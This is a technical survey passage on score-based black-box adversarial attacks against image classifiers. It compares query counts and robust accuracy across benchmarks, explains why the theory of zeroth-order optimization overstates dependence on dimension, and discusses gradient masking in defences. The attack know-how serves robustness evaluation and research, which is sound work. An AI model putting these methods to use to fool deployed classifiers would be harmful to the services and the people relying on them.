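The benchmark also reports targeted attacks on two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, with a bound of 0.03 and a limit of 100,000 queries. Attacks succeeded much less often than on the ordinary network, yet their mean query counts were similar. These means are again biased because they include only successful attacks, which are mostly on the easy photographs. Means adjusted for the failed attacks would be much higher.

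MCG had the highest success rate and the lowest query count on these networks. Across all the defences tested, its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the ordinary ResNet-50. The ranking by surrogate access therefore held in this harder test, though the margin depends on which surrogates the attacker can get.

### Undefended baselines from 2026

Papers on defences also report attacks on the undefended network, to show how much the defence helps. Dashtbani and colleagues introduced none of the five attacks in their baselines, so they had little reason to favour one over another. But strong attacks make a defence look more necessary, so they had some reason to want the attacks to be strong.

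The 2026 test used an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries for all five attacks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 74 queries, compared with 73 in the original Square Attack paper. The averages for the other attacks changed more. The bandit attack's fell from 727 to 428, while SignHunter's rose from 129 to 314. The bandit attack therefore needed 5.6 times as many queries as SignHunter in the 2020 test but only 1.4 times as many in 2026, although the architecture, bound and query limit were the same. A difference of less than a factor of two or three between query counts from separate papers is thus weak evidence that one attack is better.

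On CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed the fewest queries on all three networks. Its lead was large on ResNet-18, with 115 queries against 213 for the next attack, but small on VGG-16, with 261 against 274 for SignHunter. SignHunter and the bandit attack tied on ResNet-18, while SignHunter needed fewer queries on VGG-16 and the bandit attack needed fewer on WideResNet-28-10. ZO-signSGD, which steps along the signs of an estimated gradient, had the lowest success rate on every network, falling to 79% on ImageNet.

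### Adjusted means for each setting

The table gives adjusted means, calculated from the published failure rates and query counts with the formula above. None of these attacks uses a surrogate. Figures in the same row are for the same network, norm, bound and budget. The first eleven rows come from the Square Attack paper and the last four from Dashtbani and colleagues. The images are from ImageNet except where the table names CIFAR-10.

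| Goal | Network | Norm, bound | Budget | NES | Bandit | Parsimonious | SignHunter | SimBA-DCT | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | – | 1,264 | 861 | 566 | – | 226 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | – | 857 | – | 139 | – | 73 |
| Untargeted | VGG-16 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | – | 586 | – | 125 | – | 31 |
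| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | L-infinity, 0.016 | 10,000 | – | – | – | – | – | 1,498 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.016 | 10,000 | – | – | – | – | – | 680 |
| Untargeted | VGG-16 | L-infinity, 0.016 | 10,000 | – | – | – | – | – | 472 |
| Untargeted | Inception-v3 | L2, 5 | 10,000 | – | 2,320 | – | – | 3,970 | 1,732 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 10,000 | – | 1,555 | – | – | 1,778 | 682 |
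| Untargeted | VGG-16 | L2, 5 | 10,000 | – | 1,479 | – | – | 1,206 | 454 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 100,000 | – | 30,940 | 7,184 | 9,817 | – | 4,584 |
| Targeted | Inception-v3 | L2, 5 | 60,000 | – | 30,169 | – | – | 38,079 | 33,263 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,463 | 466 | – | 314 | – | 74 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | 397 | 213 | – | 213 | – | 115 |
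| Untargeted | VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | 639 | 338 | – | 274 | – | 261 |
| Untargeted | WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | 395 | 210 | – | 282 | – | 119 |

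## Why query counts depend on dimension

Score-based attacks fool Inception-v3 with a few hundred or a few thousand queries. In the standard theory of zeroth-order optimization, however, working without gradients multiplies the number of steps by the dimension $d$, which is 268,203 for this network. Much of the gap between theory and practice appears even in the simplest case, an exactly linear loss.

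### A whole attack on a linear loss

A linear loss has the same gradient $g$ everywhere, so measurements from different steps can be pooled. A budget of 10,000 queries pays for $K$ = 5,000 opposite pairs, and each pair gives one slope. If the attack moves in proportion to its estimates and stays clear of the perturbation bound, it ends at

$$\delta = -\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{K} (g \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

The sum doesn't depend on which pair belonged to which step. An attack with 200 steps of 25 pairs ends at the same point as one with a single step of 5,000 pairs. The cosine similarity between this total and the best direction, $-g$, is about

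$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{d + K}} = \sqrt{\frac{5{,}000}{273{,}203}} \approx 0.14$$

Steps of fixed length give nearly the same result. A step of 25 pairs has a similarity of 0.0097. Over 200 steps, the useful parts add up in full, while the errors are almost perpendicular to one another and grow only as $\sqrt{200}$, so the similarity rises by a factor of 14, again to 0.14. Using only the signs of each estimate, as the NES attack does, lowers the final similarity to about 0.11, however the pairs are divided among steps.

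*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives the standard rate for smooth losses, which follows the same pattern. With $P$ directions per step and $T$ steps, the average squared length of the gradient falls as $\sqrt{d/(PT)}$, so the rate depends on $P$ and $T$ only through their product. On a real network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, which is a reason to prefer many small steps.

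With tiles 6 pixels wide, the search has only about 7,500 dimensions, and 5,000 slopes cover two thirds of them. Least squares recovers the tiled gradient with a similarity of $\sqrt{5{,}000/7{,}500} \approx 0.82$, while a plain average reaches only $\sqrt{5{,}000/12{,}500} \approx 0.63$. In the full space the two methods are almost equal, because 5,000 random directions are nearly perpendicular. In the tiled space the directions overlap, so a plain average counts some parts of the gradient several times and nearly misses others. An attacker can avoid this by choosing perpendicular directions, for which the plain sum and least squares agree.

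Both figures still have to be multiplied by $c$, the similarity between the true gradient and its tiled version. If $c$ were 0.5, the results would be 0.41 with least squares and 0.32 with a plain average, two to three times the 0.14 for the full space. Tiling matches the full space when $c$ is 0.17 with least squares and 0.21 with a plain average.

### How much similarity is enough

An attacker doesn't need the best perturbation, only one that crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Let $r$ be the L2 distance from the photograph to that boundary, measured in the steepest direction. On a linear loss, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ and similarity $c$ does as much as a perfectly aimed one of length $c\epsilon$. It succeeds once $c\epsilon$ reaches $r$, which takes about

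$$K \approx d\left(\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

pairs of queries. For untargeted errors on Inception-v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a mean length of 0.373. With that as $r$ and an L2 bound of 5, the formula gives about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 queries. In the tests in *Prior Convictions*, NES averaged 2,938 queries at this bound. The close match is partly luck, since NES also failed on a third of the photographs and the distance $r$ varies between photographs.

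An L-infinity bound leaves more room as the dimension grows. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the largest possible fall in a linear loss is about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$, and following the signs of an estimate with similarity $c$ achieves a share $c$ of it. The dimension then cancels:

$$K \approx 1.6\left(\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

This may explain why NES needed only five times as many queries on Inception-v3 as on a CIFAR-10 network, even though Inception-v3 takes 87 times as many input values. The squared ratio of the Carlini–Wagner distances for those two sets of images, 0.373 and 0.180, would predict 4.3 times as many queries. The comparison is loose because the distances come from untargeted attacks and the query counts from targeted ones, and the two measurements used different CIFAR-10 networks.

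The formula greatly underestimates the absolute number of queries. At a bound of 0.05, it predicts about 175 queries for an untargeted attack on Inception-v3, a tenth of what NES needed. Changing every value by 0.05 moves the image an L2 distance of 26, and the gradient is unlikely to stay constant over that distance. NES also changed each value by only 0.01 per 100 queries, so it needed at least 500 queries to reach the bound.

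### Upper bounds: a factor of d over gradient descent

General theory has to allow for losses that curve. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011), which Nesterov and Spokoiny published in a journal in 2017, is the usual starting point. It analyses a method that repeatedly measures the slope along a random direction and steps along that direction in proportion to the slope. Javeri and colleagues (2026) cite Nesterov and Spokoiny's work for the gradient estimator that score-based attacks use.

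His main results assume exact function values. They also depend on the shape of the loss. A convex loss never curves downward, so any local minimum is also a global one. A Lipschitz loss has a bounded slope but may have sharp corners. A smooth loss has a limit on how fast its gradient changes. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and its condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The table leaves out constants and the starting distance from the minimum.

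| Loss | Quantity that must fall below the target | Steps | Factor over the gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, Lipschitz, exact slopes | Expected gap to the minimum, $a$ | $d/a^2$ | $d$ |
| Convex, Lipschitz, finite differences | Expected gap to the minimum, $a$ | $d^2/a^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Convex, smooth | Expected gap to the minimum, $a$ | $d/a$ | $d$ |
| Convex, smooth, accelerated method | Expected gap to the minimum, $a$ | $d/\sqrt{a}$ | $d$ |
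| Strongly convex, smooth | Expected gap to the minimum, $a$ | $d\,\kappa \log(1/a)$ | $d$ |
| Not convex, smooth | Average squared gradient length, $a^2$ | $d/a^2$ | $d$ |

The factor of $d$ arises because a step along a random direction guarantees, on average, only $1/d$ of the decrease in loss that a step along the gradient does. If no curvature exceeds $\lambda$, a well-chosen step along the gradient lowers the loss by at least $\|g\|_2^2/2\lambda$. A well-chosen step along a random unit vector $u$ guarantees a decrease of only $(g \cdot u)^2/2\lambda$, and the squared slope $(g \cdot u)^2$ averages $\|g\|_2^2/d$. Backpropagation computes the full gradient efficiently. As Nesterov notes, a program can compute all $d$ slopes with at most about four times the computation needed for one function value.

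Nesterov also tested the theory on a quadratic function that links neighbouring variables in a chain, a standard hard case for gradient methods. To reach the highest accuracy in his first table, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps. The random method took an average of 31,055 blocks of $d$ steps each, or about $4d$ times as many steps. He suggests that the factor of four comes from his cautious choice of step size.

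These are upper bounds on the number of queries the method needs, so they can't show that an attack is slow. This matters most for losses that are neither convex nor smooth. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, has corners in its loss, so the bounds for smooth losses don't strictly apply. Qin and colleagues therefore analyse attacks with Nesterov's weaker result for Lipschitz losses. That result guarantees only that a smoothed version of the loss becomes nearly flat, and the number of queries grows as $d^3$. For Inception-v3, $d^3$ is about $2 \times 10^{16}$, but real attacks on this network finish in a tiny fraction of that number.

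### Lower bounds for pairs of queries

To show that higher dimension unavoidably requires more queries, we need a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves one for random linear losses. In each round, the algorithm picks two points, $\theta$ and $\tau$, and learns their losses, $\theta \cdot X$ and $\tau \cdot X$. Both queries use the same random vector $X$, and a new $X$ is drawn each round. The algorithm tries to minimize the average loss over a ball of radius $R$, and the mean squared length of $X$ is at most $G^2$.

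The bound concerns the expected gap between the average loss at the algorithm's final answer and the lowest possible average loss. For an L2 ball, the best algorithm still has a gap on its worst problem of at least

$$\frac{GR}{24\sqrt{k}}\,\min\{\sqrt{d}, \sqrt{k}\}$$

after $k$ pairs. Once $k$ exceeds $d$, the gap shrinks as $\sqrt{d/k}$, compared with $\sqrt{1/k}$ for an algorithm that sees each $X$ in full. An accuracy of $a$ therefore takes on the order of $d/a^2$ pairs instead of $1/a^2$ gradients. Duchi and colleagues also give a two-query algorithm that matches this rate for smooth convex losses, so the factor of $d$ can't be removed for the class as a whole.

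Sharing $X$ within a pair matters because the number of queries required for general convex losses rises to $d^2/a^2$ if every query gets its own $X$. This increase is mostly absent for linear losses. Using $m$ queries per draw of $X$ instead of two reduces the extra factor in the gap from $\sqrt{d}$ to $\sqrt{d/m}$, and the factor disappears when $m$ is about $d$.

The proof uses a hard example in which $X$ is a small multiple of an unknown vector $v$ of $d$ signs, plus normal noise. An algorithm can minimize the average loss only by working out most of the signs, and it has to work out each one separately.

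### Where a classifier departs from the worst case

An ordinary classifier always gives the same scores for the same image. Without noise, $d + 1$ queries determine a linear loss, so the rate of $d/a^2$ no longer applies, but the query count still depends on dimension. If $g$ is equally likely to point in any direction, least squares is the best an attacker can do with $K$ slopes, and it achieves about $\sqrt{K/d}$ of the largest possible fall. On Inception-v3, an attacker would need about 67,000 slopes to achieve half of that fall.

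The secret signs in the proof are also independent, so learning one gives an attacker no information about its neighbours. Tiling, the bandit attack's running estimate and surrogate models all rely on priors that make some directions more likely than others. The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely, so its lower bound doesn't apply to an attacker with such a prior.

The biggest difference is probably that optimization theory measures the distance from the minimum, while an attack ends at the decision boundary, usually long before the minimum. With fewer pairs than dimensions, Duchi and colleagues' lower bound for the L2 ball is $GR/24$, where $GR$ is the most that any loss in their class can fall between the centre of the ball and its lowest point. This limits how close to the minimum an algorithm can be sure of getting, but it doesn't rule out a fall of 7.5% of the maximum,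 which is what a typical photograph needs in the linear calculation with an L2 bound of 5.

This also suggests that dimension should matter most when $r$ is close to $\epsilon$, because the attacker then needs a large share of the possible fall. A tight bound or a robust network brings $r$ close to $\epsilon$. So does a targeted attack, because the boundary of one chosen class is usually further away than the nearest boundary. Published query counts rise in all three cases, though the linear formula is too crude to predict by how much.

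### Effective dimension

Some theorists keep the goal of reaching a minimum but replace $d$ with a smaller number. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that bounds proportional to $d$ can't explain why a few hundred steps are enough to find an adversarial image. Its alternative bound uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction.

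The argument for the factor of $d$ assumed that the loss might curve by $\lambda$ along any random direction. But if the Hessian $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, the curvature along a random direction averages only $\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. When most directions are nearly flat, the attacker can take longer steps. On a quadratic loss, the number of random steps that match one gradient step is then about

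$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$$

*Parameter-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization with Ellipsoidal Sampling* (2026) defines the effective dimension of a matrix as the ratio of its trace to its largest eigenvalue. It is 1 if the loss curves in a single direction and $d$ if it curves equally in all of them. For Nesterov's chain function, the trace is $2d$ and the largest eigenvalue is just under 4, so the effective dimension is about $d/2$. This is probably too high to have helped much, which fits the large penalty Nesterov measured.

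Yue and colleagues use a related quantity,

$$\mathrm{ED}_\alpha = \sup_x \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^\alpha$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the Hessian at $x$ in descending order. For a strongly convex quadratic loss with exact values, they prove that Nesterov's method comes within $a$ of the minimum in about $(\mathrm{ED}_1/\sigma_d)\log(1/a)$ queries. The older bound has $d\sigma_1$ in place of $\mathrm{ED}_1$. If the singular values fall off as $1/i$, their sum for Inception-v3's 268,203 dimensions is only about $13\,\sigma_1$, which improves the bound by a factor of about 20,000.

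The results for other losses are less useful to an attacker. For general convex losses whose Hessian changes smoothly, their bound is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ED}_{1/2}}{a^{1/2}} + \frac{d}{a^{2/7}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term dominates when the target accuracy is very high, but the second never falls below $d$ for a target smaller than 1. A guarantee that starts at the order of 268,203 queries says little about an attack with a budget of 10,000. The bound for losses that aren't convex has a similar term in $d$.

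The evidence that singular values fall fast is also indirect. Yue and colleagues plot the eigenvalues for a least-squares model and a three-layer network, both on MNIST. These eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's weights, but an attacker changes only the image.

The structure of standard ReLU networks gives a separate reason to expect low curvature with respect to the image. These networks divide the space of images into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels. The log margin therefore has no curvature inside a region, and the training loss curves in at most 999 directions for 1,000 classes. But an attack step can cross many regions, and the bends at their boundaries also affect the loss, so the curvature inside regions doesn't determine the effective dimension over a whole step.

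Effective dimension also leaves out the perturbation bound, because Yue and colleagues study problems in which the variables may take any value. A linear loss has no curvature, so without a bound an attacker could follow the first useful direction as far as necessary. With an L2 bound, a badly aimed perturbation can be too large, however low the curvature, and the query count again depends on the full $d$, through the formula $d(r/\epsilon)^2$.

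### Newer theory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined the assumptions under which query counts don't depend on dimension, but such assumptions are still needed. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) states that dependence on dimension is unavoidable without additional assumptions, and that several recent analyses replace the dimension $d$ with a quantity related to the trace of the Hessian. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* objects that for large language models, the effective rank that such analyses assume to be low takes too much computation to measure. This makes it hard to check whether the rank is independent of model size.

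Another way to reduce the dependence on dimension is to assume that the gradient has some structure, such as sparsity. According to *FOZO* (2026), a paper on adapting models without backpropagation, the number of queries can then grow in proportion to the gradient's intrinsic dimension and only logarithmically with the full dimension. *Prior Convictions* looked for sparsity in the gradients of Inception-v3 and found none, so this kind of result doesn't obviously carry over to image attacks.

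Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026), in *From Cursed to Competitive*, reach what looks like a stronger conclusion. They treat gradient descent as a dynamical system and its zeroth-order version as the same system with small disturbances. For strongly convex, smooth losses, they show that both versions approach the minimum at the same rate per step, with no extra factor of $d$. The zeroth-order version stops short, in a neighbourhood of the minimum whose radius depends on

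$$\frac{h\mu\lambda}{2}(d+3)^{3/2} + h\lambda\sqrt{\frac{2h\sigma^2}{t\,(\beta - 2\lambda^2 h)}}$$

Here $h$ is the step size, $\mu$ the probe distance, $\lambda$ the limit on curvature, $\beta$ the smallest curvature, $\sigma^2$ the variance of an estimate from one direction, and $t$ the number of directions per step.

Dimension reappears in both terms. For Inception-v3, $(d+3)^{3/2}$ is about 140 million, so the probe distance would have to be so small that rounding errors in the scores would become a problem. The variance $\sigma^2$ generally grows in proportion to $d$, so the number of directions used at each step must also grow in proportion to $d$ to keep the second term fixed. Farzin and colleagues state that their result counts steps and that the number of function evaluations per step may depend on the problem.

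The theorem also describes the average position over many random runs, but an attacker gets only one run. If an attack on a linear loss moves in proportion to its gradient estimates, its expected movement is exactly along the negative gradient, even though the movement in a single run has a similarity of only 0.14 to that direction after 10,000 queries.

### Counting the classifiers that might be there

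All of these results concern minimizing a function. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask instead how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as well as one who knows the classifier completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of the data and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. Each query returns only one of two labels.

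The attacker makes all the queries first, and must then commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries for which some attacker's rule causes at least half the achievable errors, for 99% of training sets. This count therefore isn't comparable with a query budget per image.

The main lower bound comes from counting. There are at most $2^q$ possible sequences of $q$ yes-or-no answers, so an attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ rules. If no single rule works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries. An attack therefore requires more queries when the possible decision boundaries are more varied.

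The number of queries depends on the type of classifier as well as on the dimension. Głuch and Urbanke consider points on two parallel lines in a plane, one line for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new point the label of the closest training example, so finding its boundary in one place gives an attacker almost no information about the boundary elsewhere. They prove that an attacker who wants a sufficiently large share of the achievable errors needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the classifier is instead a straight line in the same plane, two binary searches locate it, however many training examples there were.

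For high dimensions, they study a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The network has to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They argue that an attack needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, but they prove this only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere. For the network itself, the claim rests on a conjecture. An ellipsoid has about $d^2$ parameters, so they expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough.

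There is also a proven lower bound on the number of queries that grows slowly (logarithmically) with accuracy, provided that the learning algorithm's errors are spread fairly evenly over possible inputs. In the most favourable case, an attacker would need at least 17 queries against a classifier that errs on one input in a million but that a fully informed attacker could fool half the time.

The counting argument gives a much weaker lower bound when the attacker sees scores instead of labels. A label has two possible values, while a 32-bit score can have up to $2^{32}$, so the bound is 32 times smaller if each query returns one such score. If each query returns 1,000 scores, it is 32,000 times smaller, which would reduce a bound of 268,203 label queries to about nine.

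## Comparison with white-box attacks

Compared with a white-box attack, a score-based attack may fool the classifier on fewer images, need larger perturbations, or use more computation. On small images, ZOO nearly matched the Carlini–Wagner attack in success rate and perturbation size but needed far more computation.

Tests with a fixed perturbation bound combine the first two gaps. If an attack can fool the classifier only with a perturbation slightly over the bound, the attack on that image counts as a failure, which raises the measured robust accuracy.

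### Counting passes through the network

A query takes one forward pass through the network, while a step of PGD takes a forward and a backward pass. The backward pass needs about as much arithmetic as the forward pass because the attacker computes gradients only for the image, not for the weights. A hundred PGD steps therefore take about as much computation as 200 queries. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, runs the gradient attack that needs the least computation for 100 steps and Square Attack for 5,000 queries, so Square Attack uses about 25 times as much computation.

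A log on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, records AutoAttack's running times on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network ranks fourth on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the network still classified correctly after the earlier attacks.

| Attack | Budget per image | Images attacked | Newly fooled | Total time | Time per image |
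|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 steps | 9,327 | 1,937 | 0.5 hours | 0.19 s |
| APGD-T | 900 steps | 7,390 | 282 | 3.5 hours | 1.7 s |
| FAB-T | 900 steps | 7,108 | 1 | 6.3 hours | 3.2 s |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 7,107 | 0 | 13.2 hours | 6.7 s |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD-CE increases the training loss, and APGD-T targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. For each of those classes, FAB-T searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches it.

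Square Attack took 34 times as long per image as APGD-CE, more than the predicted 25 times, probably because it also spends time preparing its squares. It found no new adversarial examples, but it was run only on images that had already survived three gradient attacks, so the log doesn't show how well it would do alone.

Copying APGD-CE with finite differences would take far longer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value, and 100 steps take 614,400. At the logged 1.3 milliseconds per query, that is nearly 14 minutes per image instead of a fifth of a second.

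These times matter mostly to someone testing their own model. An attacker on a remote service pays for queries and risks detection, whereas a white-box attacker can do all the work privately.

### Where gradients win

Square Attack fools undefended ImageNet networks on almost every image at the usual L-infinity bound, which leaves white-box attacks little room to do better. The difference between them is clearer on adversarially trained networks. The table gives the robust accuracy of four such networks against each attack run separately, as reported in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the AutoAttack paper.

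| Images | Bound | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 90.8% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.016 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet | L2, 3 | 55.3% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 46.6% |

On the first network, which Mądry and colleagues trained, Square Attack reduced accuracy 79% as much as APGD-T did. On the other three, it reduced accuracy 32% to 46% as much. The linear calculation for NES suggests that the gaps arise because an attack under an L2 bound needs more queries in higher dimensions, and because a badly aimed perturbation is less likely to fool a robust network.

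A better schedule of square sizes would not close the gap, since the learned one of Yatsura and colleagues hardly helped at 5,000 queries.

Networks have become much more robust since 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for the L-infinity bound of 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%. The leading model has 73.7%, compared with 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. On the fourth-ranked model, the one in the log, APGD-CE alone reduced accuracy to 73.9%, and the two other gradient attacks lowered it to 71.1%.

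### Where gradients lose

PGD, a white-box attack that uses gradients, did worse than a score-based attack on the MNIST network where SignHunter was weak under L2 bounds. Mądry and colleagues had trained this network to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran PGD from 1, 10 or 100 random starting points and counted an attack on an image as successful if any run fooled the network. The score-based attacks were allowed 10,000 queries. The table gives robust accuracy.

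| L2 bound | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Bandit attack | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

At a bound of 2.5, PGD with 100 starts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Square Attack did nearly as much damage with a bound of 2.0 as PGD did with 3.0.

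Gradient-free attacks can outperform white-box gradient attacks when a network masks its gradient, making the gradient a poor guide to adversarial examples that do exist. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST networks trained against L-infinity attacks learn representations that mask the gradient for attacks in other norms. They also trained a network against gradient attacks in three norms at once, and it appeared robust to all three until gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

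They also note that thresholding, which turns every pixel black or white, works well against L-infinity attacks on MNIST. A simplified network that thresholds at 0.5 shows how this can hide the gradient. Under an L-infinity bound of 0.3, a dark pixel at 0.1 can rise only to 0.4, so thresholding still turns it black. The loss is therefore flat around 0.1, and PGD has no gradient to follow in changing the pixel. But an L2 bound of 2.5 allows 25 such pixels to rise by 0.5 each, since $25 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5^2$, which takes them all to 0.6 and turns them white. A trained network's loss is unlikely to be this flat everywhere, which would explain why PGD makes some progress from enough starting points.

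A finite-difference estimate can fail in the same way, as a simplified ZOO did on decision trees. Probing the dark pixel at 0.0999 and 0.1001 gives a slope of zero. As the probe distance shrinks, the estimate approaches the true gradient and shares its faults. Longer probes can cross a threshold, so the severity of this weakness depends on the probe distance. The bandit attack also relies on finite differences, yet it slightly outperformed PGD with 100 starts at the two larger bounds.

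Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It compares the loss before and after a large change to the image, so it isn't hindered if the loss is flat between the two images. Random search alone doesn't guarantee this advantage. SimBA is also a random search, but at a bound of 2.5 it did worse than a single run of PGD. Each step it kept had length 0.5 here, so 25 of these orthogonal steps used up the whole bound.

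Large steps can also help gradient attacks. When the AutoAttack paper compared APGD with ordinary PGD on networks that seemed to mask their gradients, PGD often did better with steps of twice the perturbation bound. The paper likens PGD with such large steps to an informed random search.

### Other ways to lose the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these seven completely and one partially. They sorted the causes of masking into missing or wrong gradients, randomly varying gradients, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations.

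A gradient can also vanish through rounding. Suppose a network's three logits are 300, 100 and 50. The runner-up's probability is about $e^{-200}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so it becomes exactly zero. The training loss then has a gradient of exactly zero, although the logits still respond to the image. APGD-T avoids this by using a loss based on the difference of logits ratio, which in its untargeted form is

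$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example it equals −200/250 = −0.8, and it would still be −0.8 if the logits were 3, 1 and 0.5.

One CIFAR-10 network in the AutoAttack tests produced probabilities very close to 1 and 0. The white-box attack APGD-CE left it with 79.7% robust accuracy, while the black-box Square Attack reduced this to 48.0%. APGD-T, a white-box attack with a more suitable loss, was the strongest of the three and left 41.2%. A score-based attacker who received only rounded probabilities would make no progress, since the scores would stay at 1 and 0 after every small change to the image.

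Another defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values are kept, making the scores jump in ways the gradient does not capture. The defence's creators reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced this to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. On a sample of 500 images, Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts reduced it to 8.0%. RobustBench now lists 7.4%, from 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE. It also cites an attack designed for this defence that reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% on a different network.

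Andriushchenko and colleagues found an even larger gap on a defence that averages the classifier's output over points around the image. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square Attack.

### Logit pairing and TRADES

Two defences from 2018 act on the logits during training. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to different images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Researchers had already broken both with PGD, but they needed up to 10,000 restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack once per image, with up to 20,000 queries.

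| Defence | Images, L-infinity bound | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandit attack | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Pairing | CIFAR-10, 0.063 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing | CIFAR-10, 0.063 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

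"Many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Even with one step per restart, 10,000 restarts would take as much computation as about 20,000 queries, and PGD normally takes many steps. Square Attack therefore achieved similar results on MNIST with less computation on images that resisted attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD with restarts remained the stronger attack.

Square Attack also did well against adversarial training on MNIST, where there is less reason to suspect a broken defence. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly weighs accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. At an L-infinity bound of 0.3, the best white-box attack reduced the robust accuracy of its MNIST network to 93.33%, and Square Attack reduced it further to 92.58%. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reached 88.25%, slightly weaker than the best white-box result of 88.13%. Square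 Attack used many queries for these results, with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries for an image on which every restart failed.

In the AutoAttack tests, one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries beat all three gradient attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks. On the ninth, Square Attack and APGD-T both reduced robust accuracy to zero.

### What a black-box win means

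Anyone who has the weights can also run a black-box attack, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack outperforms the gradient attack in a test, the gradient attack is failing, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of the warning signs of masked gradients. The network can still have some robustness, as TRADES does with a robust accuracy of 92.58%.

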